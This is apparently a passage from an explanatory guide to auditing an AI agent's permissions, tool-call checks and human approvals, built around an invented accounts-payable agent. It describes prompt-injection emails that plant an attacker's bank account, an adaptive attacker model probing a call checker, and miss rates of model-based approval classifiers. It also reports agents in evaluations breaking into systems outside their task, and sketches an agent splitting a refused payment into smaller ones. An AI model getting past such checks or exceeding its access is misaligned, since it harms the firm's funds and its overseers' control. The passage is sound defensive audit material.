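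The accounts-payable agent has all three elements, since it reads strangers' emails, sees bank details and sends messages and money. Under this ceiling, it couldn't do its whole job in one session. The firm could use one agent to turn emails into fixed fields, such as an invoice number and an amount, and a second agent to make the payment without seeing the emails. The second agent should take the bank account number from the vendor record, since an attacker could put a false account number in an email.

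Splitting the work between agents helps only if there are limits on what the first can direct the second to do. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how the permissions of several agents in a firm may combine, and looks for risky configurations at the design stage. Microsoft advises firms to analyse permissions together, because roles that are reasonable individually can combine to allow a harmful sequence of actions. This audit therefore needs to check whether any of the firm's other known agents can change a vendor record at the accounts-payable agent's request.

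### Limits on totals

The $5,000 rule limits each payment but not the total. Thirty payments of $4,900 would each comply with the rule and together move $147,000 without anyone's approval.

A limit on the running total would prevent this. If the firm allowed $25,000 per vendor per week without approval, the agent could release five payments of $4,900, or $24,500, and a person would have to approve the sixth. An attacker could spread the payments over several vendors, so the firm also needs a limit for all vendors together. The firm could also limit the number of payments. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends credentials that allow only a fixed number of operations, because this limits the damage even if the firm is slow to withdraw the credentials. The agent released 1,200 payments in six months, or between six and seven a day, so 30 in one day should stand out, though the firm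 would have to allow for busy days at the end of the month.

The invented firm's policy sets no limit on totals, so the auditor reports this gap, like split payments, as a weakness in the design of the $5,000 rule.

Limiting the total information an agent gathers is harder than limiting the total money it spends. An agent may properly look up one supplier's prices at a time, but after a few hundred look-ups, together they reveal the firm's whole purchasing strategy. Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of mechanisms and found that eight don't limit this accumulation at all. The other two, information-flow controls, which track where data may go, and provenance tokens, which record how an action came about, limit it only partially. The researchers conclude that firms need a new kind of check that compares the whole sequence of calls with the task.

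Budgets for access predate AI agents. According to Parkinson and colleagues, a 2004 report for the American intelligence community proposed risk tokens, with riskier access to documents requiring more tokens. A firm can already set a crude budget by limiting how many vendor records the agent may read per day. This would slow bulk copying, but it treats harmless and revealing records the same.

### What permissions can't control

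Permissions limit what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access. The accounts-payable agent could still pay a fake invoice for $3,200 or pay a real one twice, even with permission for only the eight operations it needs.

Finer limits partly address the objection. Requiring each payment to match an approved, unpaid invoice controls how the agent uses its power to pay, and would prevent the duplicate. It wouldn't prevent payment of a fake invoice that someone had approved by mistake. Permissions also can't establish whether the goods arrived or the price was fair.

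Permissions also limit the loss, whatever causes the agent to go wrong. If the credential can't change a bank account, the agent can't use it to do so, even if a clever email misleads it or a more capable model later runs it, provided the payment service enforces the limit. The agent can still misuse the permissions it needs for its work, so the auditor has to examine how it used them. The auditor compares a sample of payments, including small ones, with the invoices, orders and delivery records, and checks whether the work the firm approved called for each payment.

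## Testing whether the limits are enforced

The accounts-payable agent's $5,000 limit protects the firm only if a control blocks or holds any larger payment the agent tries to release. The auditor has to find where that control operates, check whether every payment passes through it, and try some calls that it should block.

### Five places to put a limit

A firm can write a limit into the prompt, rely on the model's training, or check tool calls in the harness, in a gateway or in the service that receives them. A gateway is a server that relays calls from several agents to the tools.

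| Place | What it can see | What gets past it | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text in the current conversation | Injected instructions, model errors, and summaries that drop the limit | A copy of the prompt, but no record of a check |
| Model's training | The same text | Harmful requests that look like part of the task, and a change of model | The developer's test results, and any refusals in the transcript |
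| Harness | Tool, arguments, user, task and earlier calls | Other programs with the same credential, and tools that skip the check | An entry for each decision, if the firm logs them |
| Gateway | Calls from all connected agents, but often not the conversation | Direct connections to the service, and tools that run locally | A central log outside the agent's control |
| Receiving service | Credential, operation, amount and the current record | Any call that the credential permits, even if it has nothing to do with the task | The service's own log, which includes callers the harness doesn't know about |

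A limit in the prompt can disappear while the agent works, because many harnesses replace the older parts of a conversation with a summary when it gets too long. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which these summarisation methods kept on average only 17% of the constraints users had set. It also cites a study of the instruction files people write for agents, in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness. An auditor who finds the $5,000 limit in the prompt should therefore ask to see the code that enforces it.

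Training protects some models much better than others. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports tests of 27 models in which a planted instruction presented a forbidden action as necessary for the user's task. The 15 flagship models attempted the action in 19% of trials on average, and the 12 cheaper ones in 60%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never attempted it, while GPT-4o mini always did. The test environment blocked the actions, so these rates measure attempts rather than successful attacks. If the accounts-payable harness switches to a cheaper model when the usual one is busy, the firm could lose most of this protection even though its rules stay the same.

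The harness has the most information about the task, while the receiving service is the hardest to bypass. The $5,000 limit depends only on the amount and the approval, so the payment service is the best place to enforce it, provided the service can look up approvals. The harness should check whether a payment belongs to the invoice the clerk asked about, because the payment service may never receive the clerk's request.

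### Complete mediation and borrowed authority

Complete mediation is the principle that a system should check every attempt to use a resource when the attempt is made. A system breaks this principle if it lets some calls skip the check or checks only part of a call, such as the tool's name but not the bank account the call would use.

Complete mediation matters more for agents than for ordinary programs because of prompt injection, in which an outsider uses text to exploit the agent's authority, as in the earlier example of the email with new bank details. For each call, Surapani and colleagues separate the question of who passed authority to whom from the question of where the content behind the call came from. The agent has permission to read the inbox, for example, but anyone could have written the text in it. The agent can properly take facts from an email, such as an invoice number,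 but should not rely on the email to determine which account the firm pays. The check on a payment therefore has to establish where the account number came from as well as whether the agent may release payments.

This kind of check doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack. Mellafe Zuvic assumes that the attacker has already misled the model and examines what the surrounding software does with the resulting call. An auditor can take the same approach, since no test can establish that a model will never be misled.

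### What three frameworks check by default

Many firms build agents on a framework, a library that supplies much of the harness. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public source code of three such products: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe. Shah and Kathrotia, citing this work, report that all three restrict which tools an agent can call, but none checks argument values by default.

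The frameworks use schemas to describe the form that arguments should take, such as text or a number, but by default they don't check whether a well-formed value is allowed. An attacker's account number would therefore fit the schema as well as a supplier's.

- LangChain and LangGraph find the requested tool by name, usually check the form of the arguments, and run it. Developers can attach functions that observe each call, but these don't reliably stop it. Developers can also add human approval.
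- LlamaIndex checks that the tool exists and then runs it with the model's arguments. If the tool doesn't exist, the model gets a "not found" result and the framework raises no security event, so a firm may never notice that its agent keeps asking for forbidden tools.
- The Stripe toolkit has a list of permitted actions and uses an API key with restricted permissions. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, currency and customer the model supplied.

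Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap with a simulated payment system. The test used a fixed request in place of a misled model's output. The request was to change the account that receives a merchant's money to an attacker's. LangChain's default code carried it out, and a companion test on LlamaIndex gave the same result. ScopeGate, a program Mellafe Zuvic tested that was written to fill the gap, blocked the identical request before the tool ran.

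ScopeGate allows a call only if it passes all of these checks:

1. The tool is on the firm's list.
2. Restricted arguments, such as an account number, have values that the firm has approved.
3. Any amount is an ordinary number between zero and a set ceiling.
4. The call has an idempotency key where the firm requires one. This identifier lets a service recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice.

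It refuses everything else, including calls that cause an error in the check itself. Engineers call this failing closed.

The approved values must not come from the model, even indirectly. At the invented firm, even a harness rule that allowed payments only to accounts in the vendor record would break this condition, because the agent has been able to edit that record since 3 March and could therefore approve its own payment destinations.

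One independent researcher did the framework audit, using particular versions of public code. It doesn't cover Stripe's own remote MCP server, which may have further checks. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't claim that the products contain a security flaw, because the products leave this check to the firm that builds the agent. An auditor should find out which version the firm uses and look for the firm's own code between the model's request and the tool. If there is none, the framework probably isn't enforcing the limit.

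### Four systems that check each call

The accounts-payable agent has a fixed job, so people can write its rules by hand. Writing rules for a general assistant is harder because the right recipient or file depends on the request. Four research systems use a language model for part of the rule-writing.

Most of their tests measure the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. AgentDojo, the most common benchmark, simulates office, banking, travel and chat tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the data. Agent Security Bench (ASB) covers ten other kinds of agent, and AgentLAB uses attacks that develop over many steps.

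In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a model reads the user's request and writes rules for tools and their arguments, for example that the agent may send chat messages only to Alice. Ordinary software then blocks any call that no rule allows. As the agent learns more about the task, the model can propose new rules. A solver, a program that can prove logical statements, checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones didn't. If so, the change needs approval; otherwise it takes effect automatically.

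On AgentDojo, only 6% of Progent's rule changes needed approval. The main results come from a deliberately unfavourable test in which the system approved all of them. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) focuses on attacks that keep the right tool but change a sensitive argument, such as the recipient of a payment. A model turns the user's request into a set of permissions. Each one specifies a tool, how many times the agent may use it, and where its sensitive arguments must come from. For example, the recipient might have to match the user's words or a field in a bill that the user named. Software checks these conditions on each call. If no permission covers a call, a second model decides whether to grant one.

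ToolFence's check on sources would catch a stray email that gives a new account number, but not a forged bill, which has the attacker's account number in the field where the software looks for it.

In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) narrow the firm's standing permissions for each request. Their system derives a short-lived certificate from the user's authenticated message, never from an attachment or a search result. If an agent has credentials to read and export records but the user asks only for a summary, the system hides the export tool and refuses any direct call to it. For a longer job, such as finding duplicate records and deleting one, the system issues a new certificate after the user has chosen which record to delete.

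The certificate can't add to the standing permissions, however badly the model behaves. It may still exceed the user's request, because the system can misread that request. Zhu and Wang recorded no completed unsafe actions in 306 trials, but the system accepted unsafe calls as drafts at rates between 9% and 27%. They count these drafts as excess authority, even though none were executed.

*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri et al., 2026) uses one fixed set of rules for every task. For each tool call, a model answers five multiple-choice questions: whether the user wants an action, whether the request is clear, whether the action is risky, whether the tool serves the user's goal, and whether the arguments match the request. The rules turn the answers into a decision, with refusal as the default for any combination they don't cover.

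| System | Who writes the policy | Attack success, without and with the system | Cost in blocked or extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, by Shi and colleagues | A model for each task, and people can add fixed rules | AgentDojo: 39.9% to 1.0%. ASB: 70.3% to 3.9% | Little change in completed tasks. 6% of rule changes need approval |
| ToolFence, by Li and colleagues | A model for each task, and a second model for missing permissions | AgentDojo: 21.2% to 0%. AgentLAB: 76.3% to 29.4% | Tasks completed on AgentDojo without an attack fell from 66.3% to 64.3% |
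| Intent certificates, by Zhu and Wang | The firm, with software or a model narrowing the policy for each request | No unsafe action completed, but unsafe drafts at rates of 9% to 27% | Removing the unsafe drafts cost a substantial amount of useful work |
| MetaPermit, by Ma and colleagues | People, once for all tasks | Qwen3-235B: 26.5% to 0%. MiniMax-M2.7: 2.9% to 0.1% | Tasks completed under attack fell from 62.4% to 50.1% and from 62.8% to 53.9% |

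Readers can't use these figures to rank the systems, because the researchers used different models and attacks. Even with the same model, Qwen3-max, ToolFence stopped every attack in AgentDojo but let more than a quarter of AgentLAB's longer attacks succeed.

MetaPermit reduced task completion mainly in open-ended work. On tasks involving the code-hosting site GitHub, Qwen3-235B completed 69.1% without protection and 19.2% with MetaPermit. Ma and colleagues report that MetaPermit increases completed tasks by up to 109%, but this is relative to another defence, CaMeL, rather than an unprotected agent.

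Rules derived from the user's request would help the accounts-payable agent less than they help a general assistant. A clerk who tells the agent to pay today's invoices hasn't named a vendor, an account or an amount, so the request provides little to check a payment against. Purchase orders and vendor records provide much more, so the firm would do better with a short set of human-written rules for checking each payment against those records.

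### Fixed rules and model judgement

Ma and colleagues tested whether MetaPermit's fixed rules improve on asking a model to decide. They gave the same model the same information and had it answer "allow" or "deny" directly.

| Measure | MetaPermit's rules | Direct model verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.20% | 0.61% |
| Tasks completed, MiniMax-M2.7 | 45.7% | 42.0% |
| Attack success, Qwen3-235B | 0% | 0.25% |
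| Tasks completed, Qwen3-235B | 29.3% | 12.8% |
| Calls with the same decision in all 20 runs, MiniMax-M2.7 | 42% | 32% |

Both methods stopped nearly all the attacks, so they differed more in how much legitimate work they allowed. Qwen3-235B completed more than twice as many tasks under the rules as under its own direct verdicts.

The last row comes from running 50 calls 20 times each with identical inputs. Ma and colleagues describe the rules as 31% more consistent, which is the relative difference between 42% and 32%. But 58% of the calls still got different decisions on different runs, because the rules apply to answers that a model supplies. The model gave the same five answers in every run for only 6% of calls. The rules removed some of this variation, since different answers can lead to the same decision.

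An auditor can test the rules in such a system separately from the model's answers. MetaPermit's questions have 2, 3, 2, 4 and 2 possible answers, which makes 96 combinations. The auditor could quickly run all 96 through the rules and compare the decisions with the firm's policy. Testing the model's answers takes repeated trials. If a model makes the whole decision, the system has no fixed part that the auditor can test just once.

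A fixed rule always gives the same decision on the same call, so one test for each rule can be enough if the firm can show that neither the rule nor the code that applies it changed during the period. That test should still cover more than one case. For the $5,000 limit, the auditor should try $5,000.00, $5,000.01 and an amount in the wrong format. An early version of ScopeGate accepted an amount of "not a number", the special value for undefined results, because comparing it with the ceiling didn't show that it was too high. Mellafe Zuvic found this error, which a test with $8,000 would have missed, by testing unusual values.

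Software that applies fixed rules can compare an account number with a list, but it can't easily detect whether an email to a supplier reveals another supplier's prices. A model can attempt this, although Shah and Kathrotia warn that a model-based check reads untrusted text and can itself be a target of prompt injection. The firm should use fixed rules for amounts and accounts, and add a model only for questions that need interpretation. Shah and Kathrotia also recommend recording the checking model's prompt and output, so that an auditor can examine a decision later without reproducing it.

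### Six test calls

For the accounts-payable agent, the auditor can begin with six calls in a test copy of the system with the same configuration as the real one.

| Test | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed call | Release $3,200 for an approved invoice | The payment goes through once |
| Forbidden tool | Delete a vendor | Refusal, and the vendor is still there |
| Forbidden argument | Release $5,000.01 without a person's approval | The system holds or refuses the payment |
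| Expired credential | Read a payment's status with a token that expired yesterday | The payment service refuses the token |
| Another user's credential | While working for clerk-17, release $3,200 with a different clerk's token | Refusal, because the token doesn't belong to the user who set the task |
| Second route | Send the $5,000.01 release to the payment service without going through the harness | The system still holds or refuses the payment |

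The allowed call is there because a system that refuses everything would pass the other five tests. CaMeL came close to this in Ma and colleagues' comparison, where it stopped almost every attack on three sets of open-ended tasks but completed none of the tasks.

The auditor should submit calls directly to the enforcement point rather than ask the agent to make them. If the auditor emails the agent to request an $8,000 payment and the model declines, the limit hasn't been tested, because no call reached it. Ma and colleagues had the same problem when attacks failed to mislead their agent, so they submitted 95 malicious calls directly to MetaPermit, which refused them all. Tests through the agent are still useful, but they measure the model and the limit together.

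For each call, the auditor records the response, the log entry and the state of the receiving system afterwards. All three are necessary because a tool can return an error after a payment has gone through, and a harness can refuse a call without logging it.

The auditor should test the forbidden tool at the payment service as well as at the harness. The agent's payment credential permits 12 operations that its task doesn't need. If deleting a vendor is one of them, the harness may refuse the call because it offers no such tool, but the payment service would delete the vendor for any program that presented the credential. The auditor would then report that only the harness enforces the restriction.

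The two credential tests can give misleading results. Many harnesses replace an expired token automatically, so the call may succeed with a new one, and the auditor has to check which token the payment service received. In the test with another clerk's token, the payment service may accept the call because the token is genuine and that clerk may be allowed to release payments. Only a check that compares the token's owner with the person who set the task can find the mismatch, and that check usually has to be in the harness.

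The test of a second route is the most likely to find a serious gap, because firms tend to test the route they designed. Progent can check calls by passing them through a separate server, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this mode can't control tools built into the agent, because their calls never reach the server. The accounts-payable auditor should look for other ways to move the firm's money, such as a script that holds the same credential, a bulk-payment file, or another agent that accepts requests from this one, and test each separately.

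Two incidents in 2026 showed that agents can gain access to systems they were not authorised to use. In July, OpenAI agents in a cyber security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although those systems were not part of their task. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

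### How many clean trials are enough

A check that relies on a model may block a forbidden call on one trial and allow it on the next, so the auditor needs many trials. If the trials are independent and the check fails each one with probability *p*, it passes all *n* trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The auditor wants enough trials that a perfect result would be unlikely if the failure rate were really as high as *p*. Auditors often accept a 5% chance of being misled in this way, which gives 95% confidence. Setting the probability of a perfect result to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives the number of trials:

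(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05)

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a failure rate of 1%, this is −2.9957 / −0.01005, or 298.07, which rounds up to 299 trials.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Failures this rate would mean in 40,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 400 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 40 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 4 |

A test with no failures in 299 trials supports a failure rate below 1%, which could still mean nearly 400 failures in 40,000 calls. The number of failure-free trials needed to support a low failure rate is roughly 3 divided by that rate, so supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about ten times as many trials.

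The 95% means that if the true failure rate were 1% or more, more than 95% of such tests would find at least one failure. It is not the probability that this particular check fails less than 1% of the time.

The formula applies only if no trial fails. With one failure, it takes 473 trials to support a failure rate below 1%. The auditor can't discard the failed trial or keep adding trials until the total looks good. The auditor should choose the number of trials beforehand and investigate every failure, since one may reveal a fault that affects many calls.

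The trials must also resemble the calls to which the auditor applies the result. Most of the agent's 40,000 calls were probably ordinary reads, so a random sample of them would contain few calls the check should refuse. To measure how well the check refuses forbidden payments, the auditor needs to try 299 different ones, because repeating one payment 299 times would test only how the check handles that payment. The result then applies only to forbidden payments.

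The 95 calls that MetaPermit refused came from the attack tasks in the benchmarks, so the refusals are good evidence about those attacks but weaker evidence about others. If the calls had been a random sample, the refusals would, by the same formula, be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

### Attackers who adapt

The formula assumes that the failure rate is the same in real use as in the test. An attacker tries to raise this rate by searching for calls that the check gets wrong. Suppose a check fails on one in a thousand possible wordings of a malicious email. A random test of 299 wordings would probably find no failures, but an attacker who finds a wording that gets through can send it repeatedly, and the check may then fail nearly every time.

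An attacker can benefit from repeated attempts even without learning from them. If each email has a 1% chance of success and the chances are independent, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The firm would probably have lost money even though the check met the auditor's 1% standard.

Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate against an adaptive attacker: another model, GLM-5.2, which proposed calls for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. It made 29 unauthorised attempts, and ScopeGate refused them all. Of the other proposals, 9 were malformed and 2 were harmless calls that ScopeGate allowed. This is better evidence than a test with a fixed list of attacks, but Mellafe Zuvic limits the conclusion to this attacker and 40 rounds. A more capable model or a longer test might find a gap.

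More trials can't remove this uncertainty, because the auditor doesn't know what a future attacker will try. But if the payment service enforces a fixed limit, refusing every unapproved release above $5,000 whatever the prompt contains, an attacker can't get past the limit by rewording an email and has to look for an error in the rule or a route around it. An auditor can search for both by reading the code and listing the credentials that can release money.

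For a model-based check, the auditor should report how many trials were run, who chose them and whether the attacker could learn from refusals. The firm should also estimate how much it would lose if the check failed every time. For the accounts-payable agent, that loss could be large even if the $5,000 rule worked perfectly, because the firm doesn't limit the total of smaller payments.

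## Checking human approvals

The $5,000 rule holds a large payment until somebody approves it, and the approval appears in a log. The log may not show whether the approver had the authority to approve the payment, or whether they looked at it.

### What makes an approval valid

An approval is good evidence for a payment if it meets five conditions.

| Condition | How the auditor checks it | Example of a failure |
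|---|---|---|
| The approver had the power to approve | The list of approvers in force that day | A clerk covered for a manager without a recorded handover |
| The approver saw the actual action and its arguments | A saved copy of the approval screen | The screen gave the supplier's name but no amount |
| The decision came before the action | Times from the approval system and the payment service | The approval came an hour after the release |
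| The approver could refuse | A trial refusal, and what happened after real ones | The payment goes out anyway if nobody answers |
| Nobody could alter what the person approved | A comparison of the approved details with the payment made | The agent changed the bank account after the approval |

An approver can see a tool call's arguments and still not know what the call will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found 31 in which the approval prompt gave the user too little information. In one, the user was asked to approve running a setup script, which looks routine, but approval allowed any code in the script to run. A payment request that identifies the vendor by number has the same weakness. The approver sees vendor 4471 and $7,400, but the money goes to whatever account is in the vendor record when the payment is released, and the agent can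 edit that record. The approval screen should therefore show the account number, and the payment service should check that the account still matches the approved one before paying.

The agent must also be unable to create the approval itself. If it works in the approver's signed-in browser or can write to the approval records, the auditor can't rule out that the agent approved its own request. Approvals by chat message are risky too, because the model may decide whether "fine, go on then" counts as a yes. For riskier actions, Vuppala's article in Biometric Update recommends a confirmation that the agent can't supply, such as a tap on a passkey (a sign-in key that the owner unlocks on their own device) or a biometric check that detects a live person. The auditor can list every account that can create an approval, then try to create an approval in the test system with the agent's credentials.

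In Vuppala's design, a confirmation covers one request and can be used only once. If any detail changes, the person has to confirm again. The service that carries out the action reads the approved details from the approval record, never from the agent, and first checks that the approver still has authority.

### What one approval can cover

| Approval for | What it proves | What it leaves open | Main cost |
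|---|---|---|---|
| One call | A person agreed to this action with these arguments | Whether the person read them | An interruption for every call |
| A plan | A person agreed to the steps in advance | Whether the agent kept to them | A longer read, and a later comparison of calls with the plan |
| A session | A person allowed this kind of action for a while | Every later amount and recipient | Few interruptions, but wide exposure |
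| All future cases (standing approval) | A person accepted a rule | Whether the rule suits the case at hand | Regular review of the rule |

According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, users of the coding agent Codex can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session. If a payment agent worked like this, a clerk's approval at 9 a.m. could cover a $7,400 release at 4 p.m. that the clerk had never seen. The accounts-payable firm's criterion requires approval of the vendor and the amount, so this release would be an exception. A manager could still approve twenty payments at once, provided the list showed each vendor, account and amount, and the payment service released nothing else.

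People seem to reject an agent's plans more often than its individual tool calls. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission prompts. People also reject plans when they prefer another approach, so the higher rate may not mean that they read plans more carefully.

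In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised the same simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on a model's review, and a third set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money.

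The group with standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that approved each action. Members of the standing-rules group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, a person approved 133 and 15 ran automatically. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. But an auditor shouldn't treat an "ask" rule as an approval, since someone still has to decide each case.

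### Consent fatigue

Approval for each call gives the most specific evidence, but people stop paying attention if an agent asks too often. NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it with "MFA bombing", in which an attacker sends sign-in prompts to someone's phone until the person accepts one. Even without an attacker, an agent that constantly asks for permission can get users into the habit of clicking "allow" so the work can continue. The log still contains a named person's consent, but NIST argues that consent given this way undermines the accountability it was meant to provide.

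Anthropic has published the most data on human approvals. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the 93% approval rate for permission prompts mentioned earlier, and its August 2026 figure is 97%. Many of those prompts were probably for harmless commands, so Anthropic also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the research firm running the study replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

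The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a bad approval had no consequences for them. People guarding their employer's money might do better. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its product. Even so, the drop over a session is what one would expect from consent fatigue.

Many users avoid approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. Auditors who find no refusals in a log therefore have reason to check whether the agent was asking for approval.

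Experienced users rely more on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. The data cover one product, used mainly for software, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Watching also works better for code than for payments, because a developer can usually undo an edit, while a clerk who interrupts after a payment has gone through is too late to stop it.

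Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely practitioners checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, the possible consequences and time pressure. The researchers warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. A firm could make this mistake by turning a clerk's hundred quick approvals into a standing rule.

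### Approval by a rule or a second model

Developers now let software answer some approval prompts. An action may be logged as "approved" whether a person, a fixed rule or a model approved it, so the auditor has to find out which one did.

When a fixed rule approves a call, whoever approved the rule made the human decision behind it. The auditor checks that person's authority and tests the rule. When a model approves a call, the auditor should class the approval as an automated control with an error rate. The model's approval can't satisfy a criterion that requires approval by a designated person, however accurate the model is.

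Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and has to request approval to go outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a system that sends those requests to a second agent instead of a person, without changing the sandbox's limits. It calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The swap still needs its own approver and date, and the auditor needs the versions of the reviewing model and the policy it applied.

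A software update can replace human approval with approval by a model without anyone at the firm choosing the change. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans used automatic approval unless someone had set a different default. The same kind of log entry could therefore reflect a person's decision in July and a model's in September.

Claude Code's version, called auto mode, lets read-only tools and file edits within the project run without review. Most other actions go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block them. A quick first pass leans towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders only what the first one flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. This prevents the agent's explanations from influencing the decision and keeps instructions planted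 in tool results from reaching the classifier. But the classifier can't always determine where a value came from. For example, a payment reviewer built this way would receive an account number without the invoice that supposedly contained it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published error rates. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of OpenAI's system on synthetic cases. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises AmPermBench, an outside test of Anthropic's system using requests that were deliberately vague about which items the agent could change.

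| Test | Cases | Harmful or unauthorised actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: real actions that exceeded the user's request | 52 | 17% | Not measured |
| Anthropic: synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Anthropic: ordinary use by staff | 10,000 | Not measured | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: the dangerous commands shown to testers | 1,053 | 11% | Not measured |
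| Trębacz and colleagues: synthetic actions that exceeded the request | Not given | 9.7% | Not measured |
| Trębacz and colleagues: synthetic prompt injection | Not given | 0.7% | Not measured |
| AmPermBench, as reported by Machine Heart | 253 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The results vary mainly because the cases differ. With only 52 real cases, a measured miss rate of 17% is compatible with a true rate of about 8% to 30%. OpenAI's miss rate of 0.7% covers three kinds of attack. It rises to 9.8% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the extra misses minor.

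In AmPermBench, 93 of the 253 actions were file edits that auto mode allows without running the classifier. The classifier still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did review. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) notes that AmPermBench evaluates only one product. All of these tests concern coding agents, so a firm can't apply their rates to an agent that pays suppliers.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, auto mode's classifier recognised the danger but wrongly decided that something the user had said earlier covered the action. An auditor who accepts "please clear the overdue invoices" as approval for a $7,400 payment makes the same error. Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review for high-stakes systems, and it recommends that people review important production changes themselves.

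### Warning signs in the approval records

A high acceptance rate doesn't show whether the approver is careful. Suppose 3 of 300 requests are wrong. An approver who catches every error approves 297, and so does one who reads nothing and refuses three at random. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests but refused 90.3% of the synthetic actions that went too far.

Other signs in the records help to show whether anybody was reading, although each can have an innocent explanation.

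| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions within seconds | The approver had already reviewed the invoices | Whether the approver opened the invoice beforehand |
| Bursts of approvals | The firm pays suppliers on a fixed day | Whether decision times get shorter during the burst |
| Approvals at night or during leave | The approver was travelling | Sign-in records, the device used, and whether the agent could use the account |
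| Almost identical decision times | The approver follows a routine | Whether a script or browser extension pressed the button |
| A summary without the amount or recipient | A second screen showed the details | A copy of every screen the approver saw |

The most direct test is to plant a few faulty requests, as Anthropic's research firm did, and see whether the approvers refuse them. A senior manager should agree to the test beforehand, and the payment service must be unable to pay the planted requests. The approvers shouldn't know which requests are planted, or the test will measure how carefully they work when they know someone is watching.

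Auditors should also follow up refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach. If an approver refuses a $7,400 payment and the agent then sends two payments of $3,700, it may have treated the refusal as applying only to the first request. The auditor should check that no money moved after each refusal and look for smaller payments to the same vendor soon afterwards.

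### The 300 payment requests

At the invented firm, the agent made 300 requests for payments above $5,000. The approvers accepted 297 of them, or 99%, with a median decision time of four seconds. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, an approver can read 16 words in four seconds, which is perhaps enough for a supplier's name and an amount but not for an invoice.

The auditor first finds out when the decision time started. If it started when the approver opened the request, they may already have checked the invoice elsewhere, and the document system might show whether they had. If they hadn't checked it, the auditor has good evidence of weak review. But the criterion agreed before testing didn't set a minimum decision time, so a quick approval is not automatically an exception. The auditor should report the speed as a separate weakness in the control.

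The auditor also compares the 300 requests with the payment service's own list of releases above $5,000, because a payment that bypassed approval would have no request. If the lists match, the auditor draws a random sample of 59 requests and tests each against the five conditions. The firm and the auditor agreed to tolerate a failure rate of up to 5%, and chose 59 because a sample of that size with no exceptions would support a failure rate just below that limit.

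The sample contains two payments without valid approval. In one, the approver agreed to $6,200 but the agent released $9,200. In the other, the approver's name wasn't on that day's list. Two out of 59 is 3.4%, which looks acceptable, but the true rate among all 300 could easily be higher.

To find a 95% upper limit, the auditor looks for the failure rate *p* at which a sample of 59 would contain two or fewer exceptions only 5% of the time:

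(1 − *p*)⁵⁹ + 59*p*(1 − *p*)⁵⁸ + 1,711*p*²(1 − *p*)⁵⁷ = 0.05

The three terms are the probabilities of finding zero, one and two exceptions. The 1,711 is the number of ways to choose two requests from 59. The solution is about 10.3%, which makes the terms roughly 0.2%, 1.1% and 3.7%.

| Exceptions in a sample of 59 | Rate in the sample | 95% upper limit |
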